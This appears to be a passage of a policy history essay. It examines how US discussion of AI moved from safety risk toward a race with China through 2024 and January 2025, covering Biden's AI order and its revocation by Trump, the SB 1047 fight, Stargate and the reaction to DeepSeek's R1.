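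This evidence can't show the balance between race talk and risk talk in 2024. The data end before ChatGPT, the chip controls and the warnings of 2023, and the database lacked The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, which both matter in a debate about business and government. Xie and Jiang (2025), in *Digital technology races between China and the US*, fill part of the gap with 2,106 articles from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal between 2016 and 2023. They found growing "techno-nationalism", in which a country's technology becomes a matter of national power. But they read only articles about Chinese digital technology, from 5G networks to online shopping, so they couldn't tell whether stories about a race were crowding out stories about AI's dangers.

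Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, analysed 300,000 words from politicians, civil servants, companies, advocates, academics and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States (Stone 2024, in *International AI Narratives Research*). By August 2024, he had found that people from industry described AI as a race or journey with "striking discipline", while advocates and academics never settled on a common way of talking. His result suggests that industry had the more consistent story before R1. It doesn't show that the story was always about China, because he studied race metaphors of every kind, including races between companies or towards a breakthrough.

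### Safety in public, China in private

Talk of AI risk peaked in 2023. Over a thousand scientists and technology experts, including Elon Musk, asked developers to pause work on AI. Discussion of a possible AI catastrophe spread from San Francisco coffee shops to cable news and the front page of The New York Times, according to a TechCrunch piece excerpted in OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*. That same year, Altman proposed licensing AI developers at a Senate hearing, and Biden issued his AI order in October.

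Even in 2023, discussions of AI risk included arguments for innovation and for a race. When Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, presented his framework for AI legislation that June, he said innovation "must be our north star". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all six hearings in the series that began with Altman's testimony, about 15 hours with 21 witnesses. Most of the participants represented the technology industry, and Leach describes how they made alternatives to their preferred rules look like "everything from infeasible to anti-American".

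Officials seem to have gone further in private. On 18 January 2025, two days before the inauguration, the Axios journalists Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen described their background conversations with senior Biden officials. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage. The officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but every conversation "came back to China", and they calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

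This is the best evidence that race framing had taken hold among officials before R1, but it isn't enough on its own. The journalists were paraphrasing people they did not name. Officials in their last week also had good reason to want to look tough on China, since the incoming president was about to judge their record. But the account fits what the administration did. It kept adding to the chip controls in 2023 and 2024, even though they cost American companies sales.

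The private talk came partly from fear of AI itself. After ChatGPT, according to Transformer, some in the administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whichever country built it first would gain a lasting advantage. That belief gives people reason both to worry about losing control of the technology and to try to build it before China. Jason Matheny, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford. A WIRED report cited by Transformer credits him and several other officials linked to both CSET and the White House with key work on the controls. For people like him, race talk did not have to displace risk talk, because both could come from the same belief.

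The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* argues that countering China was the foundation of Biden's AI policy, and that his administration and Trump's have more in common than people assume. This is right about export controls but misleading about domestic rules. Biden's officials used the race to justify holding China back, but not to justify dropping the requirement that American developers report their safety tests.

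### Four uses of China in 2024

The prominent race arguments of 2024 had little in common beyond the opponent.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay called *Situational Awareness* in June. He predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, and wrote that "the free world's very survival is at stake". He wanted the United States to spend about a trillion dollars on computing and energy, and China was his main argument for the spending. Within months he started a hedge fund, now reportedly managing more than $1.5 billion, that invests mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. The fund gave him a financial interest in the essay's conclusion, though that doesn't show he wrote the essay to sell the fund.

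In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed an "entente", an idea he credited to a draft from RAND, a research organisation that advises the government. Allied countries would build AI quickly and keep the key chips from their rivals. They could then offer authoritarian governments a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming democracies, and confront those that refused with a stronger, AI-equipped military. The proposal centres on rivalry, and Anthropic would gain commercially if Chinese developers fell behind. But researchers alarmed by the speed of OpenAI's progress founded Anthropic, so Amodei's proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that race talk is the opposite of risk talk.

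Arguments about China played a smaller part in the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release and made developers liable for certain harms. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote it with support from groups worried about catastrophic risk. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their representatives.

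But most of the opposition was about domestic concerns. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, describes a coalition of academics and start-up founders who objected to the liability provisions and expected the bill to stifle research and open-source development. Weiss-Blatt is a fierce critic of AI-risk campaigners and had no reason to leave out a good argument against the bill, yet she hardly mentions China. The website used China as an additional argument against a bill that many people already disliked for other reasons.

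In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the year's most dramatic proposal, a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The commission advises Congress on the security effects of America's economic relations with China, so its main argument was almost certainly about China. Altman had made the same comparison to the Manhattan Project with intelligence officials seven years earlier. The commission could only make recommendations, but an official body was openly calling for a race to AGI two months before R1 came out.

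Only the campaign against SB 1047 used competition with China mainly to stop a safety rule. Aschenbrenner wanted vast construction, Amodei wanted export controls and an alliance, and the commission wanted a government programme. Race framing was common and respectable by the end of 2024, but people had not yet agreed that it meant deregulation.

### Did industry sell Washington the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim argue that technology companies and investors promoted the idea of a race because it served their interests. Lu set out their case in Transformer, which Hashim edits, and described the underlying paper, *When the Chips Are Down*, as forthcoming. It has since appeared as a preprint, and Rendall and colleagues cited it in October 2026 as an unpublished paper dated 28 April.

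The case that race talk had already displaced risk talk rests on who argued that the United States was racing China and what they stood to gain. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepares data for training AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Palantir, a software company whose chief executive talks about China in similar terms, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen used the language of AI safety to argue against regulation, writing in an essay that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance.

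The idea that industry was behind the race story predates the article. In 2019, AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, named technology companies and the defence establishment as the loudest voices behind the "arms race". It has also argued that since the mid-2010s people with industry motives have used the arms race idea mainly to push back against regulation. Transformer has its own interest here, as the article discloses, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also supports work on the dangers of AI.

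Several facts fit the thesis badly. Transformer dates American fear of losing the race to 2017, but Cruz was warning about China in 2016. The Chinese plan was also real, and American executives played no part in it. According to a study reported in the South China Morning Post's *China’s hi-tech progress reshaping global politics*, China's rise to near technological parity with the United States drove the change in American policy between 2017 and 2023. On that account, officials were reacting to China's capabilities and would have worried even without lobbying.

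Some of the most effective advocates of the race framing also came from outside the industry. The officials who designed the chip controls had worked in universities, think tanks and government, and the controls hurt Nvidia, America's leading AI chipmaker. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature, found that state actors and policy pundits largely drove the framing because they saw AI as central to national security. It also cites critics who say the framing exaggerates China's abilities and promotes commercial interests.

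The evidence is also limited, because a company can make an argument without persuading anyone. At least one of the officials Altman tried to convince in 2017 saw through his attempt. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that with the word "China" attached "you can get it done". That helps explain why companies used the word so much, but it also implies that Washington was already receptive.

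Much of the disagreement comes from conflating general competition between China and the United States with a race to AGI. The two countries clearly competed over chips, military uses and leadership in the AI industry. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that "the competition itself is real", but warned that people use it to justify other policies that deserve separate scrutiny. It is less clear that the two countries were racing to AGI. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main national strategy, doesn't mention AGI, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led push would need. Some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, do want to build AGI, but Rendall and colleagues still judged in 2026 that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

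The industry thesis therefore best explains how people used the idea of a race in domestic politics, especially against SB 1047. It leaves out too much to explain where the idea came from or why officials restricted chips. Still, by January 2025 companies had spent years using news about China to argue about American policy.

### How risk talk lost ground

People writing at the time attributed the 2024 decline in risk talk to causes that had little to do with China. Their accounts are especially useful because they predate late January 2025, so hindsight about R1's importance could not have influenced them.

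Axios's *Doomers have lost the AI fight* appeared in May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. Sutskever had briefly sided with the board members who removed Altman the previous autumn, and Axios called him the company's last influential leader known to question its push to release AI quickly. "Doomers" is a dismissive name for people who think AI might wipe out humanity. In Axios's view, their scenarios looked far-fetched as the public got used to the limits and frustrations of actual AI tools. Axios wrote that accelerationists, who thought AI's benefits so great that slowing it down would be a crime, now controlled the industry's money, but it did not mention China.

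Axios did qualify its headline. It said the doomers, and the critics concerned with bias and misinformation, still had "some footholds in Washington", where the Biden AI order was starting to have an effect and Congress was just beginning to discuss legislation. Axios was declaring a winner in Silicon Valley, which had settled on "develop first, ask questions later", while the debate in government was still open.

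TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* (2025) reached a similar conclusion on New Year's Day, less than three weeks before R1's release. It argued that a "practical and prosperous vision" of AI, which also enriched its promoters, had drowned out the warnings. The article does mention China, as part of Andreessen's case for fast development with few rules, which he also claimed would prevent monopolies. It also gives weight to growing investment and to what AI models had shown of their potential and limits.

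Weiss-Blatt argued in Techdirt that the campaigners had caused the backlash themselves, by frightening people in 2023 and then asking for far too much in 2024. Some proposed a 20-year pause. Others wanted to restrict models by the amount of computation used in training, and she pointed out that one such threshold would have banned Llama 2, an open model that Meta had already released. Her tone is hostile, with talk of doomsday cults, and she says little about why people were worried. But her explanation doesn't depend on China either.

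Weiss-Blatt's two main American examples are the veto of SB 1047 and a report from the House of Representatives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in September, saying, in Techdirt's summary, that regulation should be workable and based on evidence. In December the bipartisan House task force on AI said there was "limited evidence that open models should be restricted", and advised Congress against undue burdens on developers "in the absence of clear, demonstrable risk". Weiss-Blatt presumably picked the sentences that suited her, but members of both parties still signed a report that put the burden of proof on people worried about AI, a month before R1.

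Risk talk was far from over. Both houses of the California legislature had passed SB 1047, and only Governor Newsom's veto stopped it. Weiss-Blatt herself counted hundreds of organisations concerned with AI's threat to human survival, backed by about $1.6 billion, though that total includes a cryptocurrency gift worth $665 million to a single institute. The federal government had paid $250,000 for a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, whose action plan suggested criminal penalties for releasing certain models. Weiss-Blatt also expected an intense fight over state laws in 2025, and the many state bills that followed made that forecast look reasonable.

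### How much had turned by 31 December 2024

The AI industry had almost completely turned from risk to race. The companies building AI had chosen speed by May 2024 at the latest, and investors were paying for campaigns against safety rules. What had yet to change was mainly what executives said in public. Axios observed that Altman could still sound like a doomer at times, "but he acts like an accelerationist". His testimony in May 2025 brought his words closer to what he had been doing for at least a year. Amodei was the exception, because he wanted to win the race and also kept warning about the technology. R1 could have given executives a better argument for speed, but it came too late to change the industry's direction.

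Among federal officials, the shift from risk to race was about half complete. They had treated AI as a contest with China since at least the 2022 chip controls, and Axios reported that they cared about it more than anything else. But they had not given up safety policy, and Biden's AI order and its reporting requirements were still in force at the end of 2024. They had yet to cite the race as a reason to remove American rules. That would require either new officials or a very good reason for the existing ones to change their minds.

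Congress is harder to place, partly because its members disagreed. Some were describing AI as a race by 2016, and the commission that advises Congress on China had just asked for a crash AI programme. The House task force leaned towards waiting for evidence of harm. Yet a Senate subcommittee had spent two years on hearings about how to oversee AI, and neither side had won a decisive vote. The shift towards race talk was well under way but not settled. Republican leaders who already favoured light regulation were due to take over the Senate in January, which was likely to push the shift further regardless of news from China.

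News coverage is the least certain of the four, and it is where R1 could have made the most difference. CSET's count stops in 2020, when leading newspapers still covered AI's dangers at least as much as a race. Journalists who looked back on 2024 agreed that warnings of catastrophe had lost their influence on the public, but they described a year of product launches and investment, with China as a minor theme. A reader who followed AI only through headlines could have finished the year thinking that the doomers had been wrong and that America was comfortably ahead. DeepSeek played no part in the first belief, but R1 could undermine the second.

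## What did the new administration and the Stargate announcement do before DeepSeek became news?

President Trump made his first decisions on AI between 20 and 23 January 2025, just before the weekend when DeepSeek's R1 model became world news. The best known was the repeal of the Biden AI order, which he had been promising for more than a year.

### A promise from 2023

President Biden signed his AI order on 30 October 2023. Trump soon began signalling that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024). Defense One (2024) reported that he promised at a rally in late 2023 to repeal it. DeepSeek was then less than six months old, and probably few people in Washington had heard of it.

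The Republican Party (2024) adopted the promise to repeal Biden's order in its platform of 8 July 2024. It called the order "dangerous" and wanted it repealed because it "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The two-sentence passage contains no argument about China, although the platform has a separate plan for "Strategic Independence from China" that covers imports, trade status and real estate. The New York Review of Books reported that Ben Horowitz, the business partner of the investor Marc Andreessen, said Trump wrote the AI passage himself.

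Another reason Trump's supporters in the technology industry wanted the repeal was competition with China. That summer Andreessen worried that America would "hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pushed ahead, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Trump told Andreessen and Horowitz that AI was "very scary" but that "if we don't win, then China wins". The men closest to the repeal were already making this argument six months before R1 came out, though people later drew it from R1.

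Some of Trump's allies had already drafted a replacement. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described a draft executive order with a section titled "Make America First in AI". It would have started "Manhattan Projects" for military technology, created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models, and ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". Employees of the America First Policy Institute, a group led by former Trump officials, had worked on it, though the institute denied that it was an official position. The order Trump signed in January includes a review of existing rules but no Manhattan Projects or new agencies, so it may not be based on this draft. Still, people around Trump were planning a roughly similar order in July 2024.

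### The revocation

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January with Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It cancels 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single list. The AI order is number 59, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump justified the whole list by attacking diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", and he gave no separate reason for revoking the AI order. If he had been reacting to a Chinese model, he would probably have mentioned China, or at least AI, in his reasons.

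Many accounts credit the repeal of Biden's AI order to the wrong Trump order. In his March letter to the Speaker, Trump reported that Executive Order 14148 had revoked it, and his own AI order of 23 January, Executive Order 14179, refers to it as already "revoked". Yet in a December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump himself credited order 14179. The OECD (2026) does the same in its database of AI policies, where it also dates order 14179 to 20 January. The mistake is understandable, because order 14179 begins by stating that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But the two orders have different rationales, and merging them wrongly suggests that Trump scrapped the safety-test rule in the name of American dominance, an argument he made three days later.

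The main loss was the requirement that developers share their safety-test results, which Biden had imposed using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The requirement ended on 20 January. Work on proposed rules also ended, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Associated Press reporters noted that little was publicly known about how the confidential exchanges had worked, which makes it hard to judge how much safety the country lost.

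Much of Biden's policy survived. Federal agencies had already finished most of the studies he had asked for, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, said the order's work was "completed, whether or not it's rescinded". The AI Safety Institute stayed open for the time being. The Conference Board, a business research group, explained that the institute had a separate legal foundation, though its future was unclear. The chip export controls also remained, as did a pending rule from Biden's last week that would extend them to more than 100 countries.

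The AP report called the repeal "a symbolic mark". That is fair for the studies that were already finished, but it understates the end of compulsory reporting, the part of federal policy that treated the most powerful models as dangerous in themselves. Even some supporters of the repeal were vague about its benefits. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, found Biden's order too long but declined to name anything harmful in it, and said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

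### Dominance as the aim

Trump's AI order of 23 January, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The stated purposes were a more competitive economy, national security and "human flourishing", a phrase that the Republican platform had also used. Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", a milder version of the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas.

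The order doesn't mention China or any other rival. Its use of "dominance" implies rivals and so fits race framing, but the text assumes throughout that the United States is ahead. Trump wrote of maintaining, retaining and sustaining leadership. If DeepSeek's V3 had alarmed his staff over Christmas, one might expect the order to mention a shrinking lead. The omission is only modest evidence that they weren't alarmed, because executive orders tend to be boastful and seldom name foreign companies.

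Trump told his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and find anything that might obstruct the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose doing so. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how the government uses and buys AI. The Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that Trump's order left open what would happen to the AI Safety Institute. The Council also saw several options for Biden's national security memorandum on AI. The administration could keep most of it, since Biden had also designed it to promote American leadership.

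Trump also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Counting from 23 January, the deadline was 22 July 2025, and the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. The law firm O'Melveny's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Issues Executive Orders* (2025) describes the plan as completing a key directive of the January order. Trump had therefore asked for a plan for American dominance in AI before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek, but R1 could still affect what officials put in it over the next six months.

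Trump gave the job to his science adviser, his national security adviser and his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Michael Kratsios became the science adviser, and David Sacks, who was in the Oval Office for the signing, was the adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. Trump had announced both picks in December, along with Sriram Krishnan as an adviser on AI policy, before DeepSeek released V3.

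All three men came from circles where people were already arguing that America had to beat China. Krishnan had been a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm behind the website warning that California's safety bill would help China. Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, whose chief executive had warned Congress about Chinese spending. Sacks had hosted a fundraiser for Trump and co-hosted the podcast on which Trump said that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had told him AI needed more energy to compete with China. Transformer describes many of these ties. These ties are weaker evidence than the advisers' own statements would be, since people don't always share their employers' opinions, but all three men had almost certainly heard the argument before late January.

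### Stargate

On 21 January, Trump announced a company called Stargate, which would build data centres in the United States for OpenAI. Larry Ellison of Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, and Sam Altman of OpenAI joined him at the White House. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), written jointly with SoftBank, names those three companies and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi, as the first equity investors. SoftBank would be responsible for financing and OpenAI for operations. Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology partners.

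The $500 billion figure was a target. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote that Stargate "intends to invest" that much over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion immediately, while they were still finalising the agreements. Son used similar terms in his remarks, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Trump spoke more loosely, telling the audience that Stargate would invest "$500 billion at least".

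The first $100 billion may not all have been new. Son recalled that he had promised Trump $100 billion a month before the announcement, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that the partners had signed their agreement the day before the announcement. Trump described Stargate as an addition to the earlier pledge, but Son presented the two as one sequence of events.

In March 2024, before either pledge, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data-centre project with a supercomputer, also called "Stargate", due in 2028. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, mentioned this report in January 2025 and said it was unclear whether the new announcement was an update of the same plan. The partners and the sum had changed. Ellison told the White House audience that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction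 in Texas. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, thought he probably meant Oracle's existing project in Abilene, which Oracle was leasing from the developer Crusoe.

None of this fits well with the executives' claim that Trump had made Stargate possible. Son told him "we wouldn't have decided to do this" unless he had won, and Altman and Ellison also said they couldn't have done it without him. They had a strong reason to give him credit, since they were standing beside a new president who had just promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. The election may well have affected the size and timing of the commitment, but it can't explain a project that was in the news ten months before the announcement or buildings that were already half built.

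The speakers said little about China in their prepared remarks. Trump mentioned it twice. He first said that "China is a competitor and others are competitors" and that he wanted the technology in the United States. Later he said the money would normally have gone to other countries, "in particular China". Ellison talked about health records and cancer vaccines. Son predicted a golden age and machines more intelligent than people. Altman said he was thrilled to be building in America but didn't name a competitor. In their announcement, OpenAI and SoftBank promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect the country's national security, but they didn't name China.

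Journalists were quicker to name the rivalry with China. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) called Stargate a sign that the "U.S.-China race for artificial intelligence" was starting to depend more on computing power than on clever programming. Although a specialist defence publication might be expected to see Stargate this way, DeepSeek did not prompt the framing, since the article was last updated on the afternoon of 22 January, before the alarm over R1.

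### Biden's last order and Wang's advertisement

The push for data centres had support from both parties. On 14 January, six days before leaving office, Biden signed an order opening federal land to AI data centres and encouraging them to use renewable power. In *Statement by the Vice President on the Executive Order*, Kamala Harris spoke of "securing our global leadership on AI". OpenAI had also argued for building in America that month, in a policy paper called an "Economic Blueprint".

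Trump kept Biden's order on land. Asked about it at the Stargate event, he seemed not to know of it but said it "sounds to me like it's something that I would like". Michigan Public (2025) called this rare common ground between the two presidents, and Lawfare suggested that Trump spared the order because he wanted the industry to grow. In a passage about space and AI quoted by GZERO Media, Harris had told the Democratic convention in August 2024 that she would make sure "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century". The parties differed over whether winning required fewer safety rules.

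Wang made the most explicit appeal for a race that week. On 21 January, the day after he attended the inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." According to Transformer, a code on the page led to a letter about China's fast-growing AI abilities and a five-point plan for beating China. Wang ran a company with large Pentagon contracts, so he stood to gain if the government agreed with him.

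DeepSeek released R1 only the day before the advertisement ran, which leaves little time for R1 to have prompted it. But V3 had been out for almost four weeks, and a letter about China's surging abilities could easily have been written with it in mind. Wang was following DeepSeek closely, and on 23 January he told CNBC from Davos that its model was roughly level with the best American ones. But he had been warning Congress about China well before then, so V3 can at most have given him a fresh example.

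### What the dates rule out

Decisions a government made before DeepSeek became news cannot have been responses to that news. This is the main argument against the view that DeepSeek caused the shift from risk to race, and it is close to conclusive for the decisions of 20–23 January. But it only rules out the public alarm as a cause, because insiders could have known about DeepSeek's V3 model since late December. The table shows how far back each decision goes and what V3 could still have affected.

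| Decision or statement | Earliest sign | Date made | What V3 could have affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal of the Biden AI order | Trump's campaign promises, late 2023 | 20 January 2025 | Almost nothing |
| Stargate | Press report of a project with the same name, March 2024 | 21 January | Perhaps the urgency of the final talks |
| Wang's advertisement | His earlier warnings to Congress | 21 January | Its timing and examples |
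| Trump AI order | Allies' draft of a similar order, July 2024 | 23 January | Its wording or emphasis |
| A national action plan | The Trump AI order itself | Ordered 23 January, published 23 July | The decision to ask for one |

Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is the clearest case of a decision that predated V3. He had promised the repeal more than a year before V3 existed, put it in his party's platform, and carried it out within hours of taking office. V3 could have played a part only if he had been about to break that promise before the model's release in late December, and nothing suggests that he was.

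Whether V3 influenced the Trump AI order is a more open question. The order was drafted or revised in the weeks after V3 came out, and Sacks and Krishnan followed the industry closely enough that they had very likely heard of the model, but that doesn't show that they acted on it. The Republican platform had already promised to lead the world in emerging industries, and the allies' draft had already called for America to be first in AI, so V3 isn't needed to explain the order's aim of dominance. No document that would show V3's influence, such as an early draft or a briefing that gives it as a reason, has become public. Sacks did cite R1 in support of the repeal, but only afterwards, to argue that Trump had been right.

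R1 got some attention in Washington during those days. The Washington Times (2025) reported on 21 January that Trump had repealed Biden's order and, in the same article, that DeepSeek had released a model it considered "on par" with OpenAI's. The article also said that Trump supporters who feared Chinese dominance saw the repeal as a way to stay competitive. So at least one reporter had connected the two events before the market fell, and readers of a conservative newspaper could have done the same.

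Even so, the article mentions R1 as background and doesn't suggest that it motivated Trump. Among the supporters it quotes, Bob Gourley, a former chief technology officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, celebrated a defeat for "AI doomers". Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, praised the end of "government overreach", though it also wanted the United States to remain the world's technology leader. Both could already have cited R1 on 21 January, but neither mentioned DeepSeek in the remarks the newspaper printed.

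DeepSeek could also have affected how people justified the new policies and responded to them. In his first week, Trump abolished the main federal safety rule and made dominance the goal, but he and his partners said fairly little about whom they were racing. R1 could have given them a rival to name. It could also have made Democrats and cautious Republicans more willing to accept policies they would otherwise have fought. The order of events can't settle either point, because both concern what people did after 24 January with decisions already made.

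Accounts of this period can credit DeepSeek with too much. *7 Implications from the DeepSeek AI Release* (2025), by the centre-left think tank Third Way, placed Stargate on the second day of Trump's term and the market shock on the seventh, which is the right order. It then listed the possibility that "accelerationism" might become Republican orthodoxy as an implication of DeepSeek, but the reasons it gave were Andreessen's influence in the party and Vice President JD Vance's advisers from the technology industry, both of which predate R1. Its prediction that safety rules would suffer depends more on DeepSeek, because the reason it gave was how cut-throat the rivalry had come to look.

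### Thierer's explanation and the election

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who testified at three congressional hearings on AI in 2025, thinks the White House did much to bring about the change. In his R Street account of the two Senate hearings, he writes that Biden's officials had written about AI in "ominous tones". Trump then repealed Biden's AI order, signed his own, sent Vance to argue against heavy regulation in a February speech, and turned the AI Safety Institute towards promoting the industry. Thierer believes these moves encouraged AI developers to change their approach.

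He says the new White House policy was likely "part of the reason" for the shift by Altman and other executives. His explanation is mainly about companies. He reports that the race with China had become the dominant concern in Congress, but doesn't trace how individual members came to hold that view or consider whether DeepSeek moved any of them. So R Street Institute plausibly explains why executives stopped asking for regulation, but explains less fully why senators stopped offering it.

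Thierer also opposed Biden's order himself. In R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the platform's promise an "unsurprising backlash" to an "overzealous" order and argued that Biden should not have tried to make AI law by decree. If he was right about the backlash, the shift began as a reaction to Biden's October 2023 order, and the new administration was acting on opposition that had been building for fifteen months.

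If Americans had already turned from worrying about AI to wanting to win the AI race, and elected Trump partly for that reason, then his election and his repeal of Biden's order were signs of a shift already under way. That would make it harder to argue that the administration caused it.

The election mattered, as Senator Ted Cruz said when he attributed Washington's new focus on China to the voters who had elected Trump, but few of those voters can have been choosing an AI policy. Fortune reported in July 2024 that AI had not become a top concern for voters. The Republican platform opened with twenty promises on subjects such as the border, inflation and taxes, none of them about AI. In an Ipsos survey from November 2023, cited in The New York Review of Books, more than 70% of Americans, in both parties, wanted standards to test AI and ensure its safety.

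This makes the administration a better candidate for a real cause. The election put people in office who had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, but it was decided mostly by prices and immigration and had little to do with AI. If a few hundred thousand votes in the right states had gone to Harris instead, the reporting requirement would probably have stayed in force on 21 January, although she would still have talked about beating China.

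The election did reflect a change among a small group of technology investors. They had kept their distance from Trump in 2016, or had supported Democrats, but moved towards him in 2024. Many of them disliked Biden's executive order on AI, and for them the administration was partly a result of what they already wanted. The industry had also chosen speed over caution by the spring of 2024, so Trump can't have caused that choice. He changed which public statements benefited executives. Wang and others who had worked with Biden's officials were soon praising the new team, and Altman and several of the largest AI companies, including Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, each gave $1 million to the inauguration fund.

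## What did people say differently once DeepSeek became news?

Trump made his first decisions on AI before the alarm over DeepSeek, but the alarm could still have changed how people talked about them. Between 24 January and the middle of February 2025, investors, politicians and executives explained what they thought R1 meant. Most of the best-known speakers already believed there was a race with China and used R1 as a new example of it.

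### From engineers to the stock market

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and specialists noticed it first. *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) tracked posts about DeepSeek in 17 groups on Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Soon after the release, posting rose slightly in the four groups closest to AI, which included computer scientists and engineers. Posting in the other groups stayed largely flat until 27 January.

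The story spread more widely over the weekend of 25–26 January. DeepSeek's phone app was free, so anyone who heard that it matched ChatGPT could try it. By Monday the 27th, the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store.

The stock market fell the same day. Nvidia lost 17% of its value, or $589 billion, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock-market history. The previous record, also Nvidia's, was $279 billion in September 2024, according to Bloomberg data in The Edge Singapore. Fortune's *DeepSeek what it means for tech stocks* (2025) reported steep falls at Broadcom, TSMC and ASML, which also depend on demand for chips. *Donald Trump says DeepSeek should be a wake-up call* (Nolan, 2025) put the loss across all US stocks at $1 trillion.

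The market fall probably did more than R1's test scores to put DeepSeek on front pages, since a record loss is news even to people who have never used a chatbot. This fits the Bluesky data, in which the share of users who had mentioned DeepSeek in the previous 24 hours peaked on 28 January in ten of the eleven groups with enough posts to analyse. But the App Store ranking and the sell-off became news on the same day, so we can't tell from the data which one people were reacting to.

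Some of the online excitement was organised. Graphika, a company that tracks influence campaigns, found that Chinese state, state-linked and other pro-China accounts had celebrated R1's release. They framed it as part of a race, claiming that R1's low cost and strong performance threatened America's ability to dominate the AI industry. Graphika published no figures for how many posts there were or how many Americans saw them, so its finding can't show that the campaign made R1 famous. The sell-off and the app's popularity would probably have made R1 famous anyway.

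### A story about cheap AI

Investors who sold Nvidia shares were worried more about profits than about national power. American companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres because they assumed the best AI required them. If DeepSeek could come close to OpenAI's o1 with about 2,000 weaker chips, Nvidia's customers might need far fewer chips than expected.

*Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. He thought investors had concluded that a company could be "a fast follower and capture a lot of the gains". If they were right, he said, it wouldn't be worth spending ten times as much to stay at the frontier, but nobody yet knew whether they were.

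Much of the coverage focused on the cost of AI, a rival to the race story. DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) opened with the apparent collapse of the belief that developing AI takes many billions of dollars. The Irish Times (2025) headlined an editorial on AI's cost and hype "the fever dream breaks". The focus on cost also made some race policies look worse. Trump had hosted the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, less than a week earlier, and a cheap model of nearly the same quality raised the question of why anyone should spend that much.

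Even so, R1 might not have caused such a stir if an American company had made it. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment*, argued that people would have celebrated the same model from a US university "but without the global tumult". On the day of the market fall, Platformer's *Four big reasons to worry about DeepSeek* pointed out that Google had released its own very cheap reasoning model five days earlier, "and no one cared at all". This supports Malik, but it doesn't show how much of the reaction was due to China, because Google's model was also neither free nor open, and nobody is surprised when Google releases a good model.

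### What the main speakers had said before

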